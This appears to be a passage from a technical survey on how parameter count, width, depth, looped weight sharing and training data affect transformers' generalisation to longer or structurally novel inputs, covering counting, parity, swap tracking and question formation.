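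Suppose the probability of success rises from 30% to 50% to 70% across three model sizes, and someone trains one model at each size. There is a 30% chance that a larger model fails while a smaller one succeeds. The curve would then make size look harmful, even though each increase in size improves the odds of success.

Averaging a few runs helps only somewhat. When scores form two clusters, the most common score jumps from low to high as the success probability passes about one half, even if it rose only from 45% to 55%. Zhao and colleagues found this jump for addition, while the mean over all 200 seeds rose much more smoothly.

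### How counting gets worse and then better with width

In the four-layer models, mean counting accuracy at length 60 falls as width grows, then recovers at larger widths. Zhao and colleagues also describe a range of sizes in which adding width lowers accuracy while adding depth raises it. Both changes add parameters, so parameter count alone cannot predict both effects.

The fall is easier to understand once the successful and failed runs are separated. Write q for the success probability, s for the mean score of successful runs and f for the mean score of failed ones. The mean over all runs is

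mean = q·s + (1 − q)·f

Constructed values show how the mean can fall while the successful runs improve:

| Width | q | s | f | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.490 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.400 |
| Large | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.815 |

From the small to the medium width, successful runs score better, which alone would raise the mean by about 0.10, but the probability of success falls, which lowers the mean by about 0.19. From medium to large, the scores of successful runs and the probability of success both rise, and each raises the mean.

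Zhao and colleagues found that in the counting models, the mean of the successful runs kept rising with width, and the U-shape came from changes in the probability of success. With 250 runs per size, the standard error of a success probability near one half is about 3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a large dip.

With the constructed values, a single small model is more likely to succeed than a single medium one. Someone who could test several runs and keep the best might still prefer the medium width, because its successful runs score higher.

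The mean of successful runs can rise without any run improving, because the threshold determines which runs are included. Suppose that eight of ten runs pass the 50% mark, five with a score of 0.75 and three with 0.55. Their mean is 0.675. If the three weaker runs drop below 50% at the next width, the mean of the remaining five rises to 0.75. This effect could explain some of the rise in the counting experiment. A clear gap between the clusters makes it less of a concern, since few runs then sit near the threshold.

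### Could exact-match scoring create the two clusters?

A 60-number answer with one mistake scores zero, the same as an answer with every number wrong. If each number is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁶⁰. This is 5% at p = 0.95, 55% at p = 0.99 and 94% at p = 0.999. A modest improvement in accuracy on each number can therefore greatly increase the share of answers that are entirely right.

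Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this objection to reports of sudden new abilities in large language models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of symbols that would need changing to correct them, and that the scores then improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. This may not be a good measure of arithmetic, according to the survey. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, only one symbol is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

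Their argument concerned averages at different sizes, but a similar one applies to seeds at a single size. Suppose that the error rate per number varies between runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. These error rates have no clusters, but on sequences of length 60, about 36% of the runs would score below 10% and about 31% above 90%, which would look like separate failing and successful groups.

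Zhao and colleagues tested this objection. For each test sequence, they took the model's loss on the token it predicted worst (a token is one symbol of the sequence), then averaged these losses over sequences. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Unlike exact match, it distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake.

For addition, the runs still formed two clusters at the model sizes where exact-match accuracy had shown two. This is good evidence that the runs that succeeded really differ from those that failed.

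The evidence for counting is weaker. At the sizes where exact match separated the runs most clearly, most of the density was at high losses. The groups may be less distinct than they appear from accuracy, but the way loss is measured could also produce this pattern. A run that gets 80% of its sequences right, with a worst-token loss of 10 on each of the others, has an average loss of at least 2, however low the loss on its correct answers.

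Zhao and colleagues also found the lowest probability that a model gave to any correct token in each sequence, then averaged these values across sequences. The counting runs again formed two clusters on this measure. I would give it less weight than the loss because it barely distinguishes between bad runs. For example, losses of 5 and 15 both correspond to probabilities below 1%.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues examined errors in 100-digit addition and found that, excluding two runs with near-zero accuracy, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. This suggests that exact match exaggerates the differences among the better runs, but the choice of metric doesn't explain why the other two runs got almost nothing right.

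Studies of larger language models support the same conclusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability given to the correct answer, and performance still rose sharply only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, of the reported leaps in performance.

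The dip in counting could occur with or without two clusters of runs. If the runs formed a single broad group whose scores fell and then recovered as width grew, the share above 50% would also fall and recover. The interpretation of q and s would be weaker, though, because it assumes that successful and failed runs are different kinds of run.

### Success rates in pretrained language models

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same clusters in small models that turn statements into questions and in language models. For the language models, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They ran each setting with 20 seeds.

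With 10% exam questions in the mixture, some of the smaller model's runs scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the larger model's runs beat guessing. With more than 20% exam questions, all the smaller model's runs did too, so more relevant data could make up for its size. However, the larger model trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count. It also doesn't test OOD generalisation, because the training mixture included questions of the same kind as the test.

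Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia language models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They used ten copies of each size, with different seeds from the start of pretraining, saved at many points during training. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some copies of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten copies did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

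The probability of the correct answer stayed low for a long time and then jumped between two saved versions of a model. Baherwani and colleagues traced this jump to attention patterns, which determine the earlier positions from which each head takes information. When they copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the later version into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the improvement. It could evidently already do much of the remaining computation but wasn't attending to the right positions.

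In separate experiments on artificial tasks, models with more heads reached a lower loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has its own chance of finding a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. If each head had an independent 10% chance, at least one would find the pattern 34% of the time in a model with four heads and 81% of the time in a model with sixteen.

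### Why the success probability dips remains unknown

Having more chances to find the right pattern would explain why success becomes more common as models grow, but not why it becomes less common over part of the range, because in that simple account each extra head can only help. The two settings also differ, since the smaller Pythia models failed to learn the task at all, whereas the counting models had learned it well up to length 30. For the counting models, the question is why training finds a solution that stops working somewhere before length 60.

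Zhao and colleagues attribute the U-shape to competition between solutions. This is reasonable, since extra width could at first make a length-bound procedure easier to find, and at larger widths make a general one easier still. But they do not identify the competing procedures inside the counting models, so for now the explanation mostly restates the result. Testing it would require working out what failed runs at several widths compute, and whether the medium-width failures share a procedure that is rare at other widths.

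The training settings might also explain the dip. All the counting models used the same learning rate, 0.001, which sets the size of each training step. The best rate often changes with width, so one that suits narrow models might be too high for wider ones. But if that were the only cause, we would expect accuracy to keep falling as width increases, and it recovers. Repeating the experiment with a separately tuned rate at each width would show whether the dip comes from the architecture or the training settings, and would take fairly little compute with models this small.

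Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, take a more theoretical approach. For one-layer transformers on strings of zeros and ones, they calculate the share of all parameter settings, within fixed bounds, that solve a task exactly on every input of length n. For deciding whether ones are in the majority, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n). For returning the symbol at a requested position, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n³, because small errors in the weights matter more at more distant positions.

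Going from length 51 to 511 cuts the share by a factor of about 16 for the majority task and about 1,000 for the lookup task. Zhu and Chiang trained 20 seeds for each task on lengths up to 51. At roughly ten times that length, accuracy averaged 83% on the majority task and 60% on lookup, where guessing gives 50%. When they changed the lookup model so that one source of error no longer grew with length, the share shrank only as 1/n and accuracy rose to 85%.

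The match isn't perfect, since gradient descent does not pick parameter settings at random. Adding a certain position encoding to the majority model, for example, made the share shrink much faster without hurting the model's accuracy. The method could still in principle be applied to the counting task, by comparing the share of settings that work at length 30 with the share that also work at 60. If the second share fell relative to the first at medium widths and then recovered at larger ones, that would explain the dip. Zhu and Chiang hold the width fixed as length grows, so we can't yet tell from their results whether this happens.

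## Tracking swaps and computing parity: where the parameters sit

The transformers that learned to count and add were small, and much larger ones might have extended the rules to longer inputs without help. To test this, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned (further trained) four sizes of Google's language model LaMDA, with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. They used two tasks. In parity, the model must say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. In variable assignment, it reads a short program in which each line sets a true-or-false variable, and must give the value of the last variable.

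Both are state-tracking tasks. The state, such as the running parity or the values of the variables, changes as the input goes on, and the answer depends on the final state. A procedure that updates the state once per step works on inputs of any length.

The models scored at or near 100% on new inputs of the training lengths, which went up to about 20 bits for parity and 8 lines for programs. Accuracy fell quickly on longer inputs, which went up to 40 bits and 19 lines. Size had little effect on the drop, although the largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest.

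In a further experiment, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, from 10 to 20 in training. Accuracy was 100% within that range and no better than guessing outside it. The models tended to give the same answer for all strings with unusually many ones, which is right for 21 ones and wrong for 22, or the reverse. Instead of the general rule, they had apparently learned to count the ones and match each count to an answer, which doesn't work for counts that never appeared in training.

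The learning rate and batch size also mattered, since some settings gave about the same in-distribution (ID) loss but very different accuracy on longer strings. A comparison between model sizes therefore depends partly on which settings each size gets.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2022, accuracy on longer problems was much higher, and did improve with model size, when the prompt included a few solved examples that wrote out the state after every step. Current models are far stronger but still fail at hard state tracking over long inputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well when each step set a variable to a constant. When steps incremented or swapped variables, their performance fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

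### Reusing one block

The later work most relevant to parameter count changed the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, each layer, or block, has its own weights and is applied once, so the depth is fixed however long the input is. A looped transformer applies the same block, or short stack of blocks, repeatedly, feeding each round's output into the next. It can run more rounds on longer inputs without gaining parameters.

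Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained such models on parity with up to 20 digits, and they stayed nearly perfect beyond 40. A loop can solve parity by moving the next digit into position in each round and flipping the running answer if that digit is a one. The training data contained only the final answers and the number of rounds to run. But training checks the answer for a seven-digit string after seven rounds and for an eight-digit string after eight, so the block has to do something useful in every round.

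The ordinary transformers in the comparison had 20 times as many layers as the looped block, and so roughly 20 times as many layer parameters. On addition and copying, they failed at lengths only ten beyond the training maximum, where the looped models were still almost perfect. Fan and colleagues also tried a model that reused its block but always ran it 20 times. It beat the ordinary transformer on several tasks but did worse than the models whose number of rounds varied with length. Sharing weights evidently helps less when the amount of computation can't grow with the problem.

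### Five objects and eight looped models

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the looped part itself. In its task, five people each hold a ball of a different colour. The model reads who starts with which ball, then a list of swaps, each between two people, and must say who holds each ball at the end. An answer counts as correct only if all five are right, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 120 chance of being correct. Training used 2–10 swaps, and the OOD tests used 11–19, 20–40 and 40–80.

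If E(x) stands for the input after its conversion into vectors, and F for the shared stack of blocks, the looped model computes

H₀ = 0, and Hₖ = F(Hₖ₋₁ + E(x)) for k = 1, …, K

where K equals the number of swaps. The model sees the whole input again in every round, so it need not carry the list of swaps in its working state. With a single block and 30 swaps, it applies 30 layers' worth of computation using one layer's parameters.

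Jung and colleagues compared the smallest looped model, which has 240,005 parameters, with a seven-block ordinary transformer that has about 1.4 million and uses about the same computation at the training lengths. Both scored 100% on new examples with 2 to 10 swaps. On 11–19 swaps, the looped model scored 90.6% and the ordinary one 28.1%. On 20–40 swaps, they scored 4.6% and 0.0%. The looped model uses more computation on these longer tests, because its rounds increase with the number of swaps while the ordinary model always applies seven blocks.

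The next table lists the eight looped models from smallest to largest. Accuracies are means over three seeds, and the last column ranks the models by accuracy on 20–40 swaps, with 1 for the lowest.

| Width | Blocks in the loop | Parameters | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 240,005 | 90.6% | 4.6% | 1 |
| 128 | 2 | 438,277 | 96.1% | 12.3% | 3 |
| 128 | 4 | 834,821 | 98.2% | 23.1% | 6 |
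| 256 | 1 | 938,757 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 2 |
| 128 | 6 | 1,231,365 | 97.5% | 19.3% | 5 |
| 256 | 2 | 1,728,517 | 98.7% | 24.3% | 7 |
| 256 | 4 | 3,308,037 | 99.4% | 35.1% | 8 |
| 512 | 1 | 3,712,517 | 98.0% | 15.1% | 4 |

Only the first of these models has a reported ID score. The other seven very probably had saturated ID scores too, because they all outperformed the first on 11–19 swaps, which is harder than the training range.

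Size seems to matter only on the middle test. On 11–19 swaps, seven of the eight models score within about three points of one another, and on 40–80 swaps no model gets more than 0.2% right. A study that used only one of these two tests would have found little effect of size among those seven models, because the first test is too easy to separate them and the second is too hard.

### What the rank correlation depends on

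One way to summarise the 20–40 column is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models by size with their order by accuracy. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and a difference d between each model's two ranks, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Going down the table, the rank differences are 0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1 and 4. Their squares sum to 32, which gives ρ = 1 − 192/504, or about 0.62. Larger looped models tend to do better, but with only eight models, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance a little more than one time in ten.

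Half of the 32 comes from the largest model, which has 3.7 million parameters but scores 15.1%, less than half the score of the 3.3-million-parameter model. The largest model has one wide block, while the 3.3-million-parameter model has four blocks of half the width. The same pattern appears among the smaller models, where four blocks of width 128 score 23.1% and one block of width 256 scores 12.1% with slightly more parameters.

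The pattern is much clearer when width and depth are considered separately. Wider models always do better at the same number of blocks, and adding blocks at the same width helps up to four. The six-block model of width 128 scores below the four-block one, but its three seeds gave 10.8%, 17.8% and 29.4%, so the drop could easily be noise. The mean scores of six of the eight models in the table also fall within that range, so small differences in rank deserve little weight.

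Leaving out the largest model raises the correlation from 0.62 to 0.82. Jung and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer with twelve blocks of width 256. Each block has 789,760 parameters, so the model has about 9.6 million in all, nearly three times as many as the best looped model. It got 38.1% on 11–19 swaps and 0.0% on 20–40. Adding it to the full set of models raises Σd² to 104 and lowers the correlation to about 0.13.

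The correlation between parameter count and out-of-distribution generalisation reflects the choice of models as much as the effect of size. Size roughly predicts generalisation within the looped family, but it is almost useless for comparing looped models with ordinary transformers, since the smallest looped model beats an ordinary transformer with 40 times as many parameters.

More blocks in the loop also mean more computation per swap, which could explain the benefit of depth without any role for the extra parameters. One experiment partly separates the two. Jung and colleagues gave the two-block model of width 256 more rounds at test time, without retraining. Its accuracy on 20–40 swaps rose from 20.0% with one round per swap to 29.4% with 1.25, then fell to 28.0% with two and 24.4% with three. At two rounds per swap, it applies as many blocks as the four-block model does at one, and this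 closes about half the gap to that model's 35.1%. The estimate is rough because it comes from only one seed, but it suggests that computation accounts for some of the apparent effect of parameters.

### Same size, different reach

Models with the same parameter count can also differ greatly in accuracy on longer inputs. In the experiments above, a single token stood for each swap, and the model had no explicit information about token positions. Jung and colleagues retrained the smallest looped model with the standard sinusoidal position encoding, which has no trainable parameters and adds a fixed pattern of numbers to each token according to its place in the input. ID accuracy stayed at 100%, but accuracy on 11–19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. The block had probably learned to rely on position patterns from short inputs, and longer inputs contain patterns it has never seen.

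The wording of the input also mattered. When each swap was a short sentence instead of a single token, the looped model without position encoding failed even at the training lengths. With position encoding, it reached 100% at those lengths but only 0.3% on 11–19 swaps. Looping lets a model repeat a step, but the model still has to learn a step that works anywhere in the input.

The paper that tested Claude and GPT-6 also compares six architectures with 275 million parameters each. The models trained on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments. On the hardest version of the task, which includes swaps, ordinary transformers did not fully learn even the training lengths. Two variants of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a stored table of numbers, learned them perfectly. One variant failed as soon as sequences exceeded 256 assignments, while the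 other kept working up to roughly ten times the training length.

These two versions differ in the range of a single quantity. At each token, apart from a scaling factor, the network multiplies its stored table by the matrix

I − βkkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length one that depends on the token, and β sets how strongly the token changes the table. In the version that failed at once, β lies between 0 and 1, and in the other it can go up to 2. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix exchanges two stored values exactly. With β = 1, it replaces both values by their average, and the network can no longer tell which was which. The wider range makes a swap a single reusable operation, at no cost in parameters.

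In that paper, size did affect the accuracy of language models with 275 million to 7 billion parameters that had not been trained on these tasks. It was one of the main influences, along with the type of task and the length of the input. But those models were often far from perfect even on short inputs, so larger ones still had room to improve there.

The parity experiment matches the models' sizes even more closely. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) compares a six-layer transformer of width 256 with a width-768 LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Both have about 4.7 million weights, excluding the input and output layers. When the training data gave the running parity after every digit, both learned to compute parity for strings of up to 30 digits. At 60 digits, the transformer did no better than guessing, while the LSTM was perfect.

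Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this by how much a model reuses across lengths. They estimated the fewest training examples that a model needs for each length on its own, added these up, and divided by the number needed to learn all the lengths together:

κ = (sum of examples needed for each length separately) / (examples needed for all lengths together)

κ is well above 1 if the model learns a single rule for all lengths, because examples of one length then help with the others, and about 1 if it learns a separate solution for each length. On addition modulo 5, the transformer's κ was never clearly above 1. It fell to 0.28 when the model wrote out its running totals after reading the whole input, meaning that learning the lengths separately would have taken only 28% as many examples. The recurrent networks had κ well above 1 in the formats that suited them, and those were the formats in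 which they also handled longer inputs.

This would explain why adding parameters to an ordinary transformer helps so little with longer inputs in these tasks. A larger model has more room for separate solutions, one per training length, but none of them works for the next length. The data requirements of two-layer and six-layer transformers followed similar trends, which supports this explanation only weakly because the comparison includes just two depths.

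### Why looped models still run out

The best looped model for swaps is 99.4% accurate on 11–19 swaps, 35.1% on 20–40, and almost 0% after that. Its error rate per swap must rise with length, because errors accumulating at a constant rate can't explain such a steep fall. If each swap had the same small chance of going wrong and the model never recovered, 99.4% accuracy at about 15 swaps would imply an error rate of about 0.04% per swap, and accuracy at 40 swaps would still be above 98%.

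Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked for the cause inside looped transformers that follow a chain of relations between entities, such as from a person to their employer to the employer's city. They studied the type of model that Fan and colleagues introduced, trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens. The model keeps the current entity at one fixed position and looks up the next relation in each round. It still does this on inputs somewhat longer than those it was trained on.

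At length 30, however, the stored entity is degraded even at steps that the same model handles well in shorter inputs. Over steps 12 to 19, the model took the right next step only 5.5% of the time. When Liang and colleagues replaced the stored state with the one from a matching input of length 20, this rose to 83.6%. The replacement did not change the relations in the long input, so the problem was largely in the stored state. They also found that runs that went wrong did not recover lastingly, so extra rounds did not repair the errors.

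Success at longer lengths also depended heavily on the task. In one task, the state is a whole number modulo M, and each step multiplies it by a given number and adds 1. The same type of model, with three shared blocks of width 256, generalised to longer chains for every composite M tested (25, 30, 35, 40 and 50), but of the primes 11, 19 and 29, it did so only for 11.

When M is composite, a model can take a shortcut. With M = 50, multiplying a state s by 10 and adding 1 gives 10s + 1. Multiplying that by 5 and adding 1 gives 50s + 6, which equals 6 modulo 50 for any s. Nothing before those two steps affects the answer, so a model can get long chains right by tracking only the last part. A prime M has no such pairs of multipliers, so the model must keep the full state. Liang and colleagues found signs of this shortcut inside the models with M = 50, where they could hardly detect the early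 states even when the final answers were correct. A high score on longer inputs therefore doesn't prove that a model tracks the state, and a study of model size on the composite task could be measuring how well models of each size find the shortcut.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports a worse result for rearrangements of five objects. A looped transformer's accuracy fell from 68.2% at length 40, within its training range, to 0.0% at length 1,000, while an LSTM's fell from 99.9% to 85.8%. This is weaker evidence about models that already fit their training and test data, because the looped transformer had not mastered its training lengths and its failure at 1,000 could have the same cause as its errors at 40.

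### How many settings of the weights still work

Zhu and Chiang's normalised exact-solution volume may help explain why models with equal parameter counts can differ so much on longer inputs. It is the share of parameter settings that solve a task exactly at a given length, or equivalently the chance that a model with randomly drawn weights would do so. If this share shrinks quickly as inputs get longer, a setting that works at the training length is less likely to be precise enough for longer inputs.

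For the majority and lookup tasks (MAJORITY and INDEX in the paper), the share shrinks with length. For FIRST, which returns the first symbol, the share does not shrink towards zero, because a model that attends strongly to position one can tolerate the same small errors at any length. Trained models scored 100% on FIRST at ten times the training length. For PARITY, the share is exactly zero once the length n exceeds h + 1, where h is the number of hidden units after the attention layer.

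The zero follows from the model's architecture. Attention in this one-layer model reduces the string to a single number that depends only on the proportion of ones. The hidden units turn that number into a score whose sign gives the answer. Plotted against that number, the score is a line with at most h bends, where h is the number of hidden units. It therefore has at most h + 1 straight pieces, each of which can cross zero only once. But the correct answer flips each time the number of ones goes up by one, so a string of n digits requires n flips. With eight hidden units, the score can cross zero at most nine times, so no setting of the weights can solve parity for ten digits.

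Parameter count matters here because longer inputs require a higher minimum number of parameters. Extra hidden units make a correct solution possible at greater lengths, but training on short strings doesn't determine the weights for counts that never occur in them. A loop avoids this problem because it uses the same flip for every digit. The counting models also needed a minimum depth, but that minimum did not visibly rise with length.

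For INDEX, the derivation shows which weights cause trouble. Let i be the requested position. The model gives each position j an attention score of

(ai + b)·(rj + sj²)

plus a term that is the same for every j, where a, b, r and s are trainable vectors. The score should be highest at j = i. Moving Δ places away from i changes it by

Δ(2χi² + ℓi + φ) + Δ²(χi + δ)

with χ = a·s, ℓ = 2b·s + a·r, φ = b·r and δ = b·s. The second bracket should be negative, so that the score falls away on both sides of i. The first should be close to zero, or the peak will drift to a neighbouring position.

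Since i can be as large as n, the term 2χi² stays small only if χ is within about 1/n² of zero, and ℓi stays small only if ℓ is within about 1/n. The other weights can vary over ranges that don't depend on n. Multiplying the two widths gives the 1/n³ rate for this task. Ignoring constants, χ can differ from zero by about 1/2,600 at length 51 but only about 1/260,000 at length 511, and the extra precision doesn't improve the fit to the training data.

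Zhu and Chiang checked this on 100 trained models, 20 for each of five training lengths. After scaling for training length, models with smaller χ and ℓ, both computed from the trained weights, did better on longer inputs, with rank correlations of −0.66 and −0.52. All 100 models have 58 parameters, so parameter count cannot predict which of them generalise better.

Their modified lookup model removes the stricter of the two requirements. Where the query multiplies j², the model replaces v = ai with v/√(1 + |v|²), whose length never exceeds 1 however large i becomes. The term in i² disappears, which leaves only the 1/n requirement on a combination of weights like ℓ. The change adds no parameters, and the paired runs had the same starting weights and training batches, so the change accounts for the rise in accuracy from 60% to 85%. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because they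 chose the change in advance, from the derivation.

The theory fails only for the MAJORITY model with a position encoding. Its share shrinks as 1/(n³ log n), slightly faster than for INDEX, yet its accuracy on longer inputs was 87.5%, a little higher than without the encoding. Positions are irrelevant to MAJORITY, so training may keep the position weights small and avoid most of the settings that fail at longer lengths. The calculation covers only one layer with one attention head, and nobody has yet extended it to the looped models, where an error in the shared block would recur in every round.

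## Grammar and composition: when training data allow two rules

When a counting or swap-tracking model fails on long inputs, researchers have to work out from its errors what it learned instead of the general rule. Grammar tasks make this much easier because researchers can write training data that fit two known rules equally well, then test the model on sentences where the rules give different answers.

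### Two ways to form a question

In question formation, a task that Frank and Mathis proposed in 2007, a model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary in the sentence (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which English follows), because here they are the same word.

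The two rules move different auxiliaries in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't", even though it belongs to the clause about singing, and gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule moves "does", the auxiliary of the main clause, and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

The two rules agree on every question in the training data and the ID test, so a model can score 100% there with either. They disagree on every sentence in the OOD test, where the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%. A score in between means the model applies neither rule consistently.

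Tense inflection is a similar task, in which the model puts a past-tense sentence into the present. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should agree with "zebra" and become "smiles", but a model that uses only the nearest noun writes "smile". In the training data, the two nouns are always both singular or both plural, so both rules give the correct verb.

### Success rises with depth, then falls

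*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on both tasks for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each depth. All models had width 512, so the deepest had five times as many parameters in its layers as the shallowest. A run counted as successful if its OOD accuracy ever passed 80%.

Most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep models succeeded rarely or never. This pattern appeared on both tasks, which makes it more believable, but ten runs per depth are too few to determine its exact shape. Seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a success probability from about 35% to 93%, and no successes in ten are compatible with a probability as high as 26%.

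The successes also came late. At the best depth, average OOD accuracy on question formation was below 40% when early stopping on ID validation accuracy would have ended training, and later rose to nearly 90%. On tense inflection, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, held-out accuracy rises long after training accuracy has saturated. In structural grokking, ID held-out accuracy has saturated too, and only OOD accuracy is still improving.

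Earlier studies concluded that ordinary transformers do not learn the hierarchical rule. According to Murty and colleagues, those studies stopped training too early and used models that were either shallower (one to three layers) or deeper (twelve layers) than works best.

It is unclear why the deeper models fail. Models of all depths had the same number of training steps, so the 8- and 10-layer models may simply need longer to switch rules. Training them for several times as long would show whether they eventually learn the hierarchical rule.

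### A measure that picks out the best depth

If ID accuracy can't identify the models that will generalise, an internal property of the models might. Murty and colleagues compared three. Weight norm is the overall size of the weights, which they divided by the number of layers. Attention sparsity measures how strongly the attention heads concentrate on a few earlier words. The third, tree-structuredness, needs more explanation.

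A tree-structured network builds its representation of each phrase from the phrase's parts, then combines phrases into larger ones until it has covered the sentence. An ordinary transformer can mix information from anywhere in the sentence. A transformer's tree-structuredness score measures how closely some tree-structured network can approximate its computation on a given sentence. Calculating the score also produces the best-fitting tree, which researchers can compare with the correct grammatical analysis.

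Weight norm and attention sparsity grew during training at every depth, whether or not the models generalised. The paper's introduction says both increase with depth, but its results section reports the largest norms and sparsest attention in the shallow models. Either way, neither measure distinguishes the middle depths from the others. Tree-structuredness was highest at the depth that generalised best on both tasks.

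The best-fitting trees were close to the correct ones in all the models, including those that failed the OOD test. The models that passed had computations that followed a tree more closely. Murty and colleagues measured this using training sentences, so the score can be used without OOD data. But they compared only three depths per task, so a measure unrelated to generalisation would peak at the right depth on both tasks one time in nine by chance.

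### Eighty seeds at three to six layers

Zhao and colleagues also trained question-formation models with three to six layers, width 512 and 80 seeds per setting. At three layers, OOD scores clustered around 70%, and few runs reached 100%. At six layers, most runs reached 100% and some scored 0%, much like the split in counting and addition. They conclude that the three-layer models lack the capacity to apply either rule systematically.

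Six-layer models learned the hierarchical rule far more often than three-layer ones, which agrees with the rising part of the inverted U. Only Murty and colleagues tested models with more than six layers, so the evidence that success falls in deeper models comes from their ten runs per depth. The success rates are only roughly comparable because the two sets of experiments used different training data and different numbers of training steps (600,000 for Zhao and colleagues).

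In the larger sample, models of different depths fail in different ways. A three-layer run at 70% and a six-layer run at 0% both miss an 80% threshold, but the three-layer run gives mixed answers while the six-layer run consistently applies the wrong rule. Average scores can hide this difference. If 70% of six-layer runs scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean would be 70%, about the same as at three layers. Extra depth seems to make models more systematic, which raises the chance of both a perfect score and a zero.

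### What decides between the rules

If depth makes a model systematic, something else has to determine which rule it applies. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the training data while keeping the question-formation models at six layers. The standard data include both questions and statements that the model only has to copy. The statements can include types of sentence that would show which rule is correct if they appeared as questions.

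A centre-embedded sentence puts a clause between the subject and its verb, for example by starting with "the unicorn that doesn't sing". A right-branching sentence puts the extra clause at the end, for example by ending with "the dogs that wait". Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each of three data sets, and every run scored 100% on the in-distribution test. The runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when the copied statements were all centre-embedded, but none learned it when the statements were all right-branching or when there were no copied statements.

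Copying examples can teach grammar, even though copying itself doesn't seem to require any, because the language models are trained to predict each next word of the original statement as well as of the copy. In a right-branching sentence, the auxiliary comes straight after its subject, so the previous word is nearly enough to predict it. In a centre-embedded sentence, a whole clause separates the main subject from its verb, so the model has to keep track of the subject across that clause. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree is a more efficient way to do this than a list of common word sequences, and the model can then use the same tree to form questions.

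Four-layer models gave similar results on tense inflection. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most runs did worse than chance on right-branching OOD sentences. When the share rose to 50%, most runs succeeded on both right-branching and centre-embedded ones.

Question formation requires fairly little centre-embedded data. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, making 10% of the copied statements centre-embedded raised mean OOD accuracy from near zero to about 80%, though some seeds still scored 0%. Even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded, some runs learned the linear rule.

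The variety of the training data also affects how models generalise. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 and changed how many distinct grammatical structures they contained. With fewer than five structures, models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but failed on new ones. With 50 or more, models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. Between about 5 and 20, OOD accuracy fluctuated during training, although ID accuracy stayed steady.

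They measured these swings by the average change in OOD accuracy between saved versions of the model, 2,000 steps apart:

TV = (1/T) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

where T is the number of saved versions, here 150. A single smooth climb from 0% to 100% gives about 0.007, whereas a run that alternates between 20% and 80% gives 0.6. When they varied the mixture of sentence types, the steady runs all ended at either 0% or 100%, and the less steady a run was, the less consistently it applied either rule.

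This makes the inverted U harder to interpret, because Murty and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy passed 80% at any time, even if it ended much lower. Part of the difference between depths could come from how much accuracy swings within runs. Reporting final accuracy and TV at each depth would show whether it does.

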